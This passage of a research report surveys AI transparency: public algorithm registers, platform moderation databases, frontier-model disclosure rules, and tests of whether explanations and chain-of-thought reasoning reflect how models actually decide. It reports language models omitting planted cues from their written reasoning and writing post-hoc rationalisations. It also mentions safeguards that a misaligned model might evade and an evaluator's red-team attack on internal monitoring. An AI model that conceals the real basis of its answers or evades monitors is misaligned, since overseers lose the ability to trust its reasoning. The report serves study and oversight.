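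The campaign group Open State (2024) was more pessimistic, estimating that Dutch government bodies had published only 2 per cent of their impactful algorithms after two years. The register had 675 entries at the time, so the estimate implies up to about 34,000 impactful algorithms. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as an algorithm, because a spreadsheet formula that ranks applications could qualify.

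Another method compares two lists. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish live in a lake: they mark some, release them, and see what share of a second catch carries the mark. If one list has *n*₁ systems, another has *n*₂, and *m* appear on both, the estimated total is *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*. Das and Guha matched several national registers with Public Sector Tech Watch, a European catalogue of government technology. They did not calculate totals, but their matches allow it:

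| Country | National register | European catalogue | On both | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 | About 240 |
| France | 120 | 80 | 17 | About 560 |
| UK | 133 | 135 | 6 | About 3,000 |
| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 | About 28,000 |

The Norwegian figure is plausible and suggests that the national register lists about three-quarters of the total. The other figures are much weaker. The method assumes that both lists draw on the same population and that a system's presence on one does not affect its chance of being on the other, but the lists have different rules, and about 41 per cent of the European catalogue's entries are pilot projects. Das and Guha counted only matches they could verify, and six more British matches would halve the British total. The Dutch figure is close to the one Open State's estimate implies, but with only nine matches this may well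 be a coincidence.

Procurement records are a third way to find AI systems, because an agency that buys a system usually has a contract for it. Brookings found that contractors had helped to develop 72 per cent of the American systems in full operation for which agencies gave this information. Even a perfect search of contracts would therefore miss the more than a quarter that agencies built themselves. Real searches miss more, since a contract for "case management software" may not mention the software's scoring model.

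Freedom-of-information requests can fill some of these gaps. A researcher can send every agency the same request for a list of its automated tools and compare the answers with the register. The Public Law Project, a British legal charity, built its own register of government automation partly in this way. The method is slow, and agencies can refuse on grounds such as law enforcement. Like a survey or a search of contracts, it can give only a minimum count of unregistered systems, so finding none does not prove that the register is complete.

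The missing systems are also unlikely to resemble the registered ones. Cath and Jansen (2022), cited by Peljto and colleagues, found that the early Amsterdam and Helsinki registers listed mostly uncontroversial municipal uses and no welfare-fraud detection or predictive policing. If organisations leave out their most contentious systems, a register that lists 90 per cent of systems could still omit most of the ones that people would want to challenge.

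### Statements of reasons from online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act has produced a much larger set of records. When an online platform removes a post, reduces its reach or suspends an account, it must give the user a statement of reasons that describes the restriction, the facts behind it, the law or platform rule the user broke, and any use of automated tools. All but the smallest platforms must also send a copy, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission opened in September 2023. The database comes closer than any government register to an archive of explanations for individual decisions.

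Platforms must separately publish transparency reports that give totals for their moderation and indicators of how often their automated tools make mistakes. Most do this once a year, but services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU do it twice a year.

Early studies of the database found problems with its consistency and detail. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, in *The DSA's Transparency Database* (2023), examined the 353 million records that eight large social media platforms submitted in its first 100 days. They found many inconsistencies between these records and the platforms' own transparency reports, above all at X. Kaushal and colleagues, in *Automated Transparency* (2024), analysed 131 million statements from November 2023 and concluded that the database's structure gives platforms wide discretion over what they disclose. Both studies describe the system's first months, and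 the Commission has since introduced common templates for the transparency reports.

Das and Guha, citing research on this database, observe that a standard format can still provide little context. A platform can attach the same sentence about "harmful content" to a million removals, filling in the field for the facts each time without telling any user which words in her post were the problem. Counting the different explanations per thousand removals would be a simple check for this, although a platform could pass it by varying the wording.

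The database has its own denominator problem, because it holds only the restrictions that platforms choose to classify and submit as such. A platform that quietly shows a post to fewer people may leave no record. Comparing the database with the transparency reports exposes contradictions, but the platform writes both, so an independent check needs evidence from users or from the outside audits that the Act requires of the largest services.

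### Duties on developers of frontier models

The newest reporting duties apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers wrote these rules mainly to address large-scale dangers, such as help with weapons or loss of control over a model.

| Rule | Dates | What the public gets | What only regulators get |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Summaries, normally quarterly, of risks from a company's internal use of its models; reports of serious incidents |
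| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | A safety framework | Reports of safety incidents, within 72 hours |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Published in July 2025; the AI Act's duties on these models began that August, and the Commission's enforcement powers a year later | Summaries of safety documents where necessary; the AI Act itself also requires a public summary of training data | Full safety frameworks and model reports |

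The EU code is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and those that don't sign have to show compliance another way.

The rules are new, and there is still little evidence on compliance. It is easy to check whether each company has published a framework, because the laws cover few companies and most are well known. But outsiders do not know how many models and incidents each company has, so they cannot work out what share is reported. They can see when a developer releases a model without a report, but not when its staff use a model that the public has never heard of.

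*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) examines a gap in the disclosure rules for companies' internal use of their own models. California's law calls for summaries of the risks from internal use, and the EU code requires a description of how a company has used its model, including to develop other models. Neither specifies what information about internal use a company should disclose, so two companies could both comply but file documents that a regulator cannot compare. Incident reporting is patchy elsewhere too. Fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries assessed in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) had relatively stable arrangements for it.

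None of the three rules requires a developer to explain why its model gave a particular answer to a particular person. The disclosures that Charnock and colleagues propose come slightly closer, because they include a model's results on tests of whether its chain of thought is faithful and whether people can monitor the model by reading it. A regulator with those results would have some idea of how far to trust the reasoning the model writes out.

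### Public or confidential reports

The main argument for confidential reporting is that it allows companies to give more detail. A company that knows its competitors will read a report has good reason to keep it vague. Charnock and colleagues argue that a full public account of a company's safeguards could help attackers, or a misaligned model, evade them, and that figures on computing power could reveal business plans and encourage rivals to speed up. They therefore favour public summaries, with the sensitive details going to regulators and trusted outside experts.

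Evaluators with private access can also find things that a published document would not contain. Charnock and colleagues describe how a staff member at METR, an independent evaluator, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic would have been unwise to publish the details needed for that work.

China has taken confidential filing furthest. Companies that offer AI services to the public must register their algorithms before launch and submit a security assessment, as Pi and colleagues describe. For large models, they also submit test questions and lists of blocked keywords. The public sees only a few facts, such as the company, the product and the algorithm's purpose, in Word files that the regulator releases in batches. Companies had registered 5,822 algorithms by November 2025. The system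 also partly addresses the denominator problem, since some app stores will not list a new app without a registration number, a barrier that unregistered British government tools do not face.

The main argument against confidentiality is that outsiders have to trust the regulator. Pi and colleagues doubt whether the Chinese authorities can fully verify such detailed filings, and a small office in California or New York could face the same difficulty. Journalists and campaigners can notice wrong or missing entries when the British government publishes them, but nobody outside the regulator can check a confidential filing. Confidential reports also don't directly help a person who wants to contest a decision.

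Secrecy can also cover the systems with the greatest power over people. The EU's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk systems, but those for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that the public cannot see. Police forces have a reasonable argument for hiding how a system detects suspects, but a much weaker one for hiding that the system exists or who is responsible for it. An asylum seeker who does not know that an agency used a system in her case will have trouble even asking for an explanation.

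The arguments for secrecy mostly concern technical details, so a public register could still include a basic entry for nearly every system, with the remaining details going to a regulator. The regulator could publish how many confidential filings it received, how many it checked and how many it found deficient. Outsiders could use those figures to work out a compliance rate for the filings, but they would still need surveys, contracts and information requests to look for unreported systems.

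## Tests of whether an explanation matches the model

Someone has to run the model to check whether a refusal letter matches what the system did. Most laboratory tests change an input and record whether the output moves as the explanation implies. Banks and developers can do this with their own systems, and researchers do it with models they have trained on public data, but a refused applicant can't because she has no access to the model.

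The tests suit feature attributions and counterfactuals. A language model's chain of thought needs different ones.

### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two tests for image classifiers, deletion and insertion, which have become the two most popular measures. Both start from an attribution, which ranks the pixels of an image by importance. The deletion test removes pixels in that order, most important first, and records the model's score after each step. With a good ranking the score drops quickly, so the area under the score curve is small. The insertion test adds the pixels in the same order to a blank or blurred image. With a good ranking the score rises quickly, so the area is large.

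Suppose a model scores loan applicants by f = 4a + 2b + c and approves those who score 5 or more. An applicant with a = b = c = 1 scores 7 and gets the loan. One explanation ranks her inputs a, b, c from most to least important, and another ranks them c, b, a. The tester deletes an input by setting it to zero.

| Order of deletion | Score at each step | Normalised area |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 7, 3, 1, 0 | 0.36 |
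| c, b, a | 7, 6, 4, 0 | 0.64 |

The area is the average height of the curve divided by the starting score. For the order a, b, c, the midpoints of the three steps are 5, 2 and 0.5, which add up to 7.5. The area is therefore 7.5 ÷ (3 × 7), or about 0.36. For the reverse order, the midpoints add up to 13.5, giving about 0.64. Lower is better, so the ranking that matches the model's weights scores better.

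The applicant cares more about the decision than the score. Removing a alone leaves 3 points, which is a refusal. Removing b alone leaves 5 and removing c alone leaves 6, which are both still approvals. The deletion test penalises an explanation that swaps b and c (the area rises to 0.40), even though removing either one alone would not change the decision. It would still be wrong to tell her that b and c did not matter, because removing both leaves 4 points, which is a refusal.

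These curves use only the order of the inputs. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, also test the size of each share:

infidelity = average of [φ · I − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

Here x is the original input, I is the change the tester makes to it, and φ is the list of attributions. The attributions predict how far the score should fall, and infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction. In the loan example, attributions of 4, 2 and 1 predict the effect of every deletion exactly, so infidelity is 0. Attributions of 1, 2 and 4 are wrong by three points for a and c, so deleting one input at a time gives an infidelity of (9 + 0 + 9) ÷ 3 = 6.

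### Cases the model never saw

Deleting an input can create a case unlike anything in the training data. For example, deleting the income from an application could leave a surgeon with a large mortgage and no income, and the model's score for that case is little evidence of how it treats real people. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed the same problem with images. If the pixels added to a plain background happen to form an oval, the classifier may label it a balloon.

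Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much the unfamiliar look of altered pictures affects a classifier's accuracy. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each picture from ImageNet, a standard image collection. A trained classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent. But a new model trained on the damaged pictures reached 63.53 per cent, so most of the useful information was still there, and the first classifier's accuracy fell mainly because the pictures looked unfamiliar.

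ROAR (remove and retrain) deletes the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest from every training and test image, trains a new model, and records how far accuracy falls. In tests of 18 ranking methods on three image datasets, the basic methods did no better than a random ranking, although some that combined many noisy estimates did much better.

Retraining has its own drawback because the new model is not the one that made the decision. Suppose a bank's model relies on income, but a retrained model can get much the same information from job titles. Its accuracy will barely fall, and income will look unimportant. ROAR is therefore better for finding out what information the data contains than for checking the explanation in a particular refusal letter. It also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues built 540 modified datasets and trained five models on each.

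A tester who doesn't retrain the model must choose a replacement for each deleted input, and this choice can determine which explanation scores best. In the loan example, if the tester replaces inputs with those of a typical applicant (a = 1, b = c = 0) instead of zeros, deleting a changes nothing. The best order is then b, c, a, with an area of 0.69, compared with 0.83 for a, b, c. Neither choice is a mistake, because using zeros measures how much each input adds to the score, while using typical values measures what sets this applicant apart from others.

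*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect in practice. The team scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images, with replacements ranging from random noise to a single flat value. The deletion test's ranking of the methods changed with the replacement. The team also proved that the best method changes with the replacement even for a linear model. The insertion test gave steadier rankings across 11 replacements, but for a bad reason, as 80 per cent of its score came from images far from anything in the training data. None of the existing replacements both removed the information and kept the images realistic. The team's own replacement, computed from the model under test, balanced these two aims better.

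### Stability, and the validity and size of a counterfactual

Two applicants whose incomes differ by £10 should normally get much the same explanation. Yeh and colleagues measure this with max-sensitivity, the largest change in the explanation Φ when the input x moves by no more than a small distance r:

max-sensitivity = max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

A bank could get a perfect score of zero for stability by telling everybody that income was the main factor, even if its model relied on other factors. Stability is therefore only worth measuring alongside faithfulness. Yeh and colleagues found that averaging the explanations of nearby cases often improved both.

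*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of recording a quantity such as age in bands instead of exact figures, as a bank might do for convenience. The predicted class changed in at most 5.8 per cent of cases. But in up to 94 per cent, the predicted class stayed the same while the SHAP attributions changed a great deal. The size of the attributions changed more than their order, so a letter that named the top factor would often still be accurate, while one that quoted percentages would not. With LIME, rerunning the method on the same case changed the ranking more than the bands did.

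Counterfactuals need different measures. A counterfactual x′ is valid if the model's decision for x′ differs from its decision for x, and a method's validity rate is the share of its counterfactuals that pass. Size is the distance between x and x′. A tester might count the inputs that change, or add up the changes with a weight *w* for each input:

size = *w*₁|x′₁ − x₁| + *w*₂|x′₂ − x₂| + …

The refused applicant with an income of £30,000 and one missed payment had two valid counterfactuals: an income of £45,000, or an income of £40,000 and no missed payments. The first changes fewer inputs. The second is smaller by weighted distance if the weights count a missed payment as less than £5,000 of income. "The smallest change" therefore has no definite meaning until someone sets the weights.

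A counterfactual that is valid today can also be useless by the time a person acts on it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that tells a 32-year-old to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She needs two years to save the money, and the model may treat a 34-year-old differently. It might even reject her because her balance is too high, since a higher balance does not always improve the outcome in a complex model.

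The test covers a region around the counterfactual as well as the point itself. A counterfactual is stable if it lies within a range of values for each input, and the model approves everyone whose inputs all fall within those ranges. The width of the ranges also matters, because a counterfactual that stops working when the balance changes by more than $5 is of little use.

### Methods and measures that disagree

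Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One interviewee recalled a loan refusal for which one method showed that a bankruptcy made refusal more likely and another showed that it made refusal less likely.

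Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the number of inputs that appear in both explanations' top *k*, divided by *k*. If one method's top three are income, debt and age, and another's are income, postcode and age, their agreement is 2/3. They then compared six methods using four datasets and eight models, and the methods often disagreed whatever the type of model or data. When they showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists, in 86 per cent of responses the data scientists relied on an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or said they did not know how to choose.

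*XALIGN* (2026) compared two versions of SHAP with LIME on German Credit, a widely used public dataset of loan applicants. The methods gave coherent patterns for major inputs such as the loan's size and duration, but they did not always agree on whether a given range of values counted for or against the applicant, or on how much it counted.

Faithfulness scores don't reliably settle such disputes, because different scores can rank methods differently. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), RISE had the best insertion score on ImageNet, 0.50, while DeepLIFT and ε-LRP scored 0.28. On the deletion test, where lower is better, those two came first with 0.014, ahead of RISE with 0.044. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark for tabular data, also found no method that was best in every setting.

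Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare eight measures and explain why this happens. They prove that infidelity and two other measures can each rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. The other two apply to explanations that name a set of inputs R:

- comprehensiveness = score with all inputs − score without R (higher is better)
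- sufficiency = score with all inputs − score with R alone (lower is better)

Even a small example can produce a conflict. Suppose a model gives six points for having savings, a guarantor or both, and three points for a steady job. An applicant with all three scores nine.

| The explanation names | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 9 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
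| Steady job | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Comprehensiveness ranks the job above the savings, because without the savings the guarantor would still have added the same six points. Sufficiency ranks the savings higher because they would have added six points on their own.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that most such disagreements between measures are not measurement errors. "Your savings mattered" can mean that the score depended on the savings or that the savings were enough to produce it, and each measure tests one of these readings. A tester therefore has to decide what the explanation claims before choosing a measure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends using several measures and reporting where they disagree. This is sensible, but it does not help a bank that has to send a customer a single explanation.

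*XAI-Units* (2025) points out that the true attributions are usually unknown, so the measures give only a rough idea of how one method compares with another. It proposes unit tests, modeled on the small checks that programmers run on software. The loan formula above is a similar test, because anyone can read the right ranking off its weights. A method that fails such a simple test is suspect, but passing it is weak evidence that the method can explain a model with hundreds of inputs.

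### When the explainer gets to choose

A developer looking for bugs can accept several explanations, since each may reveal something. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that having several explanations defeats their purpose when the explainer and the recipient have opposed interests. A bank that expects a refused applicant to challenge its decision has no incentive to give her grounds for doing so.

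They argue that an explanation helps the applicant contest the decision, or do better next time, only if it is true. But a complicated model has no single true reason for its output, because there is no mathematically unique way to divide the output among the inputs. Many explanations are therefore defensible, and the bank can pick the one that suits it without lying, so an outside examiner has no lie to expose.

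Bordt and colleagues identify several choices that give the bank this freedom:

- **The method.** They explained one person's result from one income-prediction model in four ways. One version of SHAP gave a large share to the person's age, while DiCE, a method based on counterfactuals, gave the largest to capital gains.
- **The counterfactual.** With a typical complex model trained on German Credit, each person had more than 100 different counterfactuals.
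- **The model.** On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even where the predictions matched. On German Credit, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another of similar accuracy.
- **The reference data.** SHAP compares a person with a reference group, and in a small constructed example, changing the group moved nearly all of the attribution from one input to the other.

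The last choice matters even for the bank's simple points model. Compared with an applicant on £40,000 with a clean record, the refused woman lost 20 points through her income and 10 through her missed payment. If the comparison is instead with an average applicant on, say, £32,000 with a clean record, she lost only 4 points through her income, less than through the missed payment. The bank could therefore truthfully give either her income or the missed payment as its main reason. Shanklin and colleagues report that the official interpretation of US credit rules gives both kinds of comparison as examples, one with applicants who only just passed and the other with all applicants.

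These experiments use small public datasets, and some illustrate a point with a single person. They show that a bank has this freedom but don't show that banks exploit it. But when Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists conflicting explanations, the answers suggested that the choice of explanation can be arbitrary even when nobody means to mislead.

Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model directly, for example for discrimination. This is good advice for finding discrimination, but an examiner who wants to know whether the bank's letters mislead people needs to compare the letters with the model.

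### Whether the decision was wrong

Even a faithful explanation from a well-meaning bank may not show an applicant whether she has grounds to contest its decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) proves this for three common explanation methods. The paper defines a decision as wrong if it differs from what the person's true data would justify under the bank's own standard of acceptable risk.

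Suppose a bank's model refuses a woman a loan, and a counterfactual explanation shows that it would have approved someone almost identical to her. If two people this similar deserve the same decision, the model is wrong about one of them. But it may be wrong about the other person, in which case the bank should perhaps refuse both.

LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. It might indicate that asking for a larger loan would raise her chances. If that is as absurd as it seems, the model's estimate is wrong somewhere near her case, but possibly by too little to change any decision. The third method, Anchors, looks for a few facts that almost always settle the decision for similar people. If those facts seem a poor reason to refuse a loan, this again suggests only that some decision near her case is wrong. Nearly every model makes some errors, so such findings are weak grounds for overturning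 a particular refusal.

These proofs make the strong assumption that the applicant's intuitions about who deserves a loan are correct. If those intuitions are wrong, the explanations don't show whether the decision was right.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of stronger evidence. The first is disagreement among equally good models. If the bank repeats its training process 100 times, varying only choices that it has no particular reason to make one way or the other, 70 of the models might refuse the applicant while 30 approve her. Either 30 or 70 per cent of the models are wrong about her, depending on which decision is correct, so a model picked at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. In general, the minimum chance of error is the smaller of the two shares.

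The second kind is a mistake in her data whose correction would reverse the decision. To find one, she needs to see the data and test other values on the model. An attribution may help her find such an error, but her grounds for contesting the decision are the error itself. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) agrees that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation, but argues that a modified use of them could better help people who want to contest a decision.

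The third kind is relevant evidence that the model did not use. For example, a student flagged by software for cheating could produce her drafts. None of the three kinds requires a feature attribution or a conventional counterfactual.

### Readable models and other replies

One reply is to use a model that needs no separate explanation. Lenders have long used scorecards, which add up points for each fact about an applicant. Scorecards are additive models, meaning that each input's contribution doesn't depend on the others. Günther and colleagues note that in such models an input's SHAP value is exactly its contribution minus the average contribution of that input. An applicant who has the scorecard can also work out how any change would affect her score, so it matters much less which reason the bank emphasises.

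Readable models may be only slightly less accurate than complex ones. In the experiments by Bordt and colleagues, logistic regression, a simple additive method, predicted credit risk correctly 74 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for a more complex model. This was one small dataset, and the gap could be larger for images or text. Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research testing this where the parties' interests conflict. A bank can still choose which inputs go into a scorecard, and the scorecard helps the applicant only if the bank shows it to her.

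Günther and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2022 critique, suggest keeping post-hoc explanations but requiring the provider to state the explanations' limits. Their example "explanation card" advises a refused applicant to open a savings account with 100 German marks. It adds that the advice holds for any larger sum as long as she does not open a checking account, and that changes in her job or number of dependants may change the decision. Their SHAP card, designed for doctors, includes a plot of how far the prediction can change when a patient's age changes. If the range is too wide, the doctor knows not to read the SHAP values as the effect of age.

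The bank would still have a conflict of interest because it would write its own cards. But each card would contain specific promises, so an applicant who followed its advice and was refused again would have shown that the bank made an error. A statement that income was "an important factor" is much harder to disprove.

Shanklin and colleagues reply instead that the law and the purpose of an explanation can narrow the choice. American lenders must give refused applicants the principal reasons, and the official interpretation requires these to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for selecting these reasons, on which the company later filed a patent application. It groups related inputs into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with a reference profile that the bank would approve. It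 then switches the factors one at a time from the reference profile's values to the applicant's, averages each factor's effect over every possible order, and names the factors with the largest effects.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite this procedure as a faithfulness measure and find that the legal setting supports some of its choices but does not determine others. A regulator could settle those by fixing the method, the reference group and the number of reasons in advance. The bank would then be much less able to pick a convenient explanation, though it would still choose the model.

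### A score for how many questions a text answers

All these measures require access to the model. Sovrano and Vitali (2022), in *How to Quantify the Degree of Explainability*, propose a score that a computer can calculate from the text of an explanation alone. They draw on the philosopher Peter Achinstein, who held that explaining something means answering questions about it. A text scores higher if it can answer more questions about the things that need explaining, and answer them more fully.

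The calculation starts with a list of topics that the text should cover, such as the result of the application and the easiest factors to change. Software breaks the text into small pieces of information and matches them to the topics. For each topic it considers a standard set of questions, including "why", "how", "what" and "in what case". A language model rates how relevant each piece is to each question, from 0 to 1. The software discards ratings below a threshold, adds up the rest, and averages the totals over all topics and questions:

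score = (1 ÷ (number of questions × number of topics)) × sum of all ratings at or above the threshold

In an example with one topic, two questions and a threshold of 0.55, ratings below 0.55 are not counted. If three pieces of text rate 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 for "why", the total for "why" is 1.3. If they rate 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for "how", the total for "how" is 0.6. The score is the average of the two totals, 0.95.

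Sovrano and Vitali tested the score on two demonstration systems, one that decides on credit applications and one that predicts heart disease. For each, they compared the full output with a version without the explanation. They repeated the calculation with two language models, which they label FB and TF.

| System | Language model | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
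| Credit approval | FB | 0.65 | 1.79 |
| Credit approval | TF | 24.00 | 32.02 |
| Heart disease | FB | 3.05 | 4.53 |
| Heart disease | TF | 27.66 | 40.12 |

The score rose every time, as the researchers had predicted, but this was an easy test. They chose topics that the two systems and their explanation tools were designed to cover, so removing the explanations was almost certain to lower the score. Adding relevant text can never lower the score, because the ratings are never negative.

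The results also depend heavily on the language model. The scale has no maximum, and TF's scores are about nine to 37 times as high as FB's for the same text. On the question "why", the credit system scored 22.2 with TF when its page announced a refusal without giving reasons, and 31.1 when the page included an explanation. The first score is about 70 per cent of the second. With FB, it is about 30 per cent. A regulator would have to prescribe the language model, the threshold and the topics before setting a pass mark.

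The score does not check whether the text is correct, so a letter that gave the wrong reason could score as well as an accurate one. A bank could still use the score to find topics that a draft letter neglects. Sovrano and Vitali did not compare the scores with people's judgements of how well a text explains, leaving that to future work.

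## Whether a language model's written reasoning explains its answer

A bank that uses a language model to assess loan applications could present the model's chain of thought as an explanation in its refusal letter, without using LIME or SHAP. That would help the applicant only if the refusal depended on that reasoning.

### Why people trust the text, and how it can mislead them

A language model's written reasoning comes before its answer, seems to lead to it and is in ordinary language. It can also be useful. When Google replaced the full reasoning of a Gemini model with summaries, users complained in *Massive Regression*, a thread on the company's developer forum. One wrote that the full text "shows me what it truly thinks". Another said they had often learned from the reasoning that a model had misunderstood a question or failed to process a document, although its final answer implied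 otherwise.

These users had good reason to want the text back, but a text that exposes some errors may still leave out the reasons for the answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways this can happen. One is post-hoc rationalisation, in which the prompt determines the answer before the model writes any reasoning, and the text is only a plausible case for that answer. For example, the applicant's postcode might determine the refusal while the text discusses her income.

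The written reasoning can also help the model reach its answer without describing how. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so writing more tokens gives it more computation, whatever the words mean. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested an extreme case in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, training models to write rows of dots before answering. The models solved two hard algorithmic problems that they could not solve when they had to answer immediately, even though the dots did not explain how they reached their answers.

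Finally, the exact choice or order of words may carry information that an ordinary reader would not notice. Each of these failures needs its own test.

### Planting a cue

A tester usually doesn't know the true cause of an answer, but can add a possible cause to the input and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. Suppose a tester takes 100 loan applications that a model approves and adds a line to each file stating that the branch manager expects a refusal. The model now refuses 30 of them, and in six of those refusals its reasoning cites the manager's view as a factor. The faithfulness score is 6 ÷ 30, or 20 per cent. The tester ignores the 70 applications that the model still approves, because the added line had no visible effect on them.

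A language model can also give different answers to the same prompt. If the tester reruns the 100 original files and the model refuses five, the manager's line probably accounts for only about 25 of the 30 refusals. The score is then 6 ÷ 25, or 24 per cent, assuming the line caused the six refusals where the text acknowledged it.

The score also depends on what counts as an acknowledgement. Suppose four more texts mention the manager's view but add that the figures alone justify a refusal. Counting them would raise the original score from 20 to 33 per cent. Testers often leave this judgement to a classifier, such as a second language model. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) examines how sensitive the results are to the choice of classifier. Two published scores are therefore hard to compare unless the testers used the same classifier and the same cues.

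Turpin, Michael and colleagues made this kind of test well known with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they rearranged the example questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always "(A)". GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then tended to choose "(A)" and wrote reasons for that answer without mentioning the pattern. Cues like this lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of 13 tasks.

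In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested newer models that developers had trained to reason at length before answering, unlike earlier models that wrote out their reasoning only when a prompt asked for it. The researchers planted six kinds of hint and counted how often a model that used a hint also disclosed it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) gives the disclosure rate as 1 to 20 per cent, although some models did better on some hints.

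Later scores vary much more. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* also cites Young (2026), who tested 12 open-weight models and found faithfulness scores from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. Training method predicted a model's score better than size did. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this research, describes a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than non-reasoning models. That comparison used only one set of exam questions and one type of cue, hints that play on a model's tendency to agree with the user. The higher scores may reflect real progress, but the models, cues and scoring all changed between studies.

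A low score is good evidence that the text leaves out real influences, but a high score is weaker evidence that the text is faithful. A model that reliably mentions a planted hint, such as a note from the manager, may still never mention another influence, such as the postcode. *Lie to Me* distinguishes faithfulness about planted hints from faithfulness in general, and cites research that found frequent unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts without hints.

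Which text the tester reads also matters. A reasoning model produces a chain of thought and then a final answer, which may contain a separate explanation. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) investigates how the two diverge in open-weight models. *Lie to Me* reviews work by Xiong and colleagues, who found that the chain of thought may be more faithful than the final answer. If so, a customer who sees only the final answer is reading the less faithful text.

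### Altering and rewording the reasoning

Another approach is to change the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this with Claude models in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes, replaced it with filler and paraphrased it.

Suppose the model writes that the applicant's income gives her 60 points, that her missed payment takes off 10, and that 50 points is below the bank's cut-off of 80. The tester changes the 60 to 100 and has the model continue. If the model now arrives at 90 points and approves her, its answer depended on the text. If it still refuses her, the text may have been irrelevant, or the model may have corrected the mistake without mentioning it. Cutting the text short avoids this ambiguity, but a model that has half an argument can sometimes work out the rest.

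Lanham and colleagues found that how much models depended on their written reasoning varied widely between tasks, and that larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most of them. *Lie to Me* reviews this work and describes faithfulness as "not a fixed property of a model". A bank therefore can't rely on a model's faithfulness score from mathematics problems to judge whether its reasoning about loans is faithful.

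The written reasoning's influence on the answer can also change partway through. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* describes an experiment that corrupted individual steps and measured how this changed the model's preference for its answer. The effect disappeared 70 to 85 per cent of the way through the reasoning. By then the answer was apparently fixed, so the remaining steps did not explain it, even if they looked sensible.

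An answer can depend on the written reasoning even when that text is only scaffolding, as Pfau and colleagues' models depended on their dots. Replacing the reasoning with filler of the same length helps show whether the words matter. If the model does just as well with the filler, it needed the extra computation and not the words. Filler gave no such benefit in Lanham and colleagues' experiments, so the words in those models' reasoning probably mattered.

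*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* proposes scoring separately how necessary and how sufficient the reasoning steps are, much as comprehensiveness and sufficiency do for the inputs in a feature attribution. The method needs only the access a paying customer has, so outsiders can use it on closed models.

The paraphrasing test checks whether a model's accuracy depends on the exact wording of its reasoning. The tester rewords the reasoning without changing its meaning, then compares the model's accuracy with each version. A drop in accuracy after rewording would indicate that the original wording carried information that a reader could not see. Lanham and colleagues found no sign of this in 2023.

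### Whether the text helps predict the model

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, test whether a model's explanation of an answer helps an observer predict what the model will do in related cases, whereas the tests so far look for specific failures. If an explanation gives income as the deciding factor, an observer who believes it should be better at predicting the model's decision when the income changes. They tested 18 frontier models, using other language models as observers, and found that the explanations improved the predictions.

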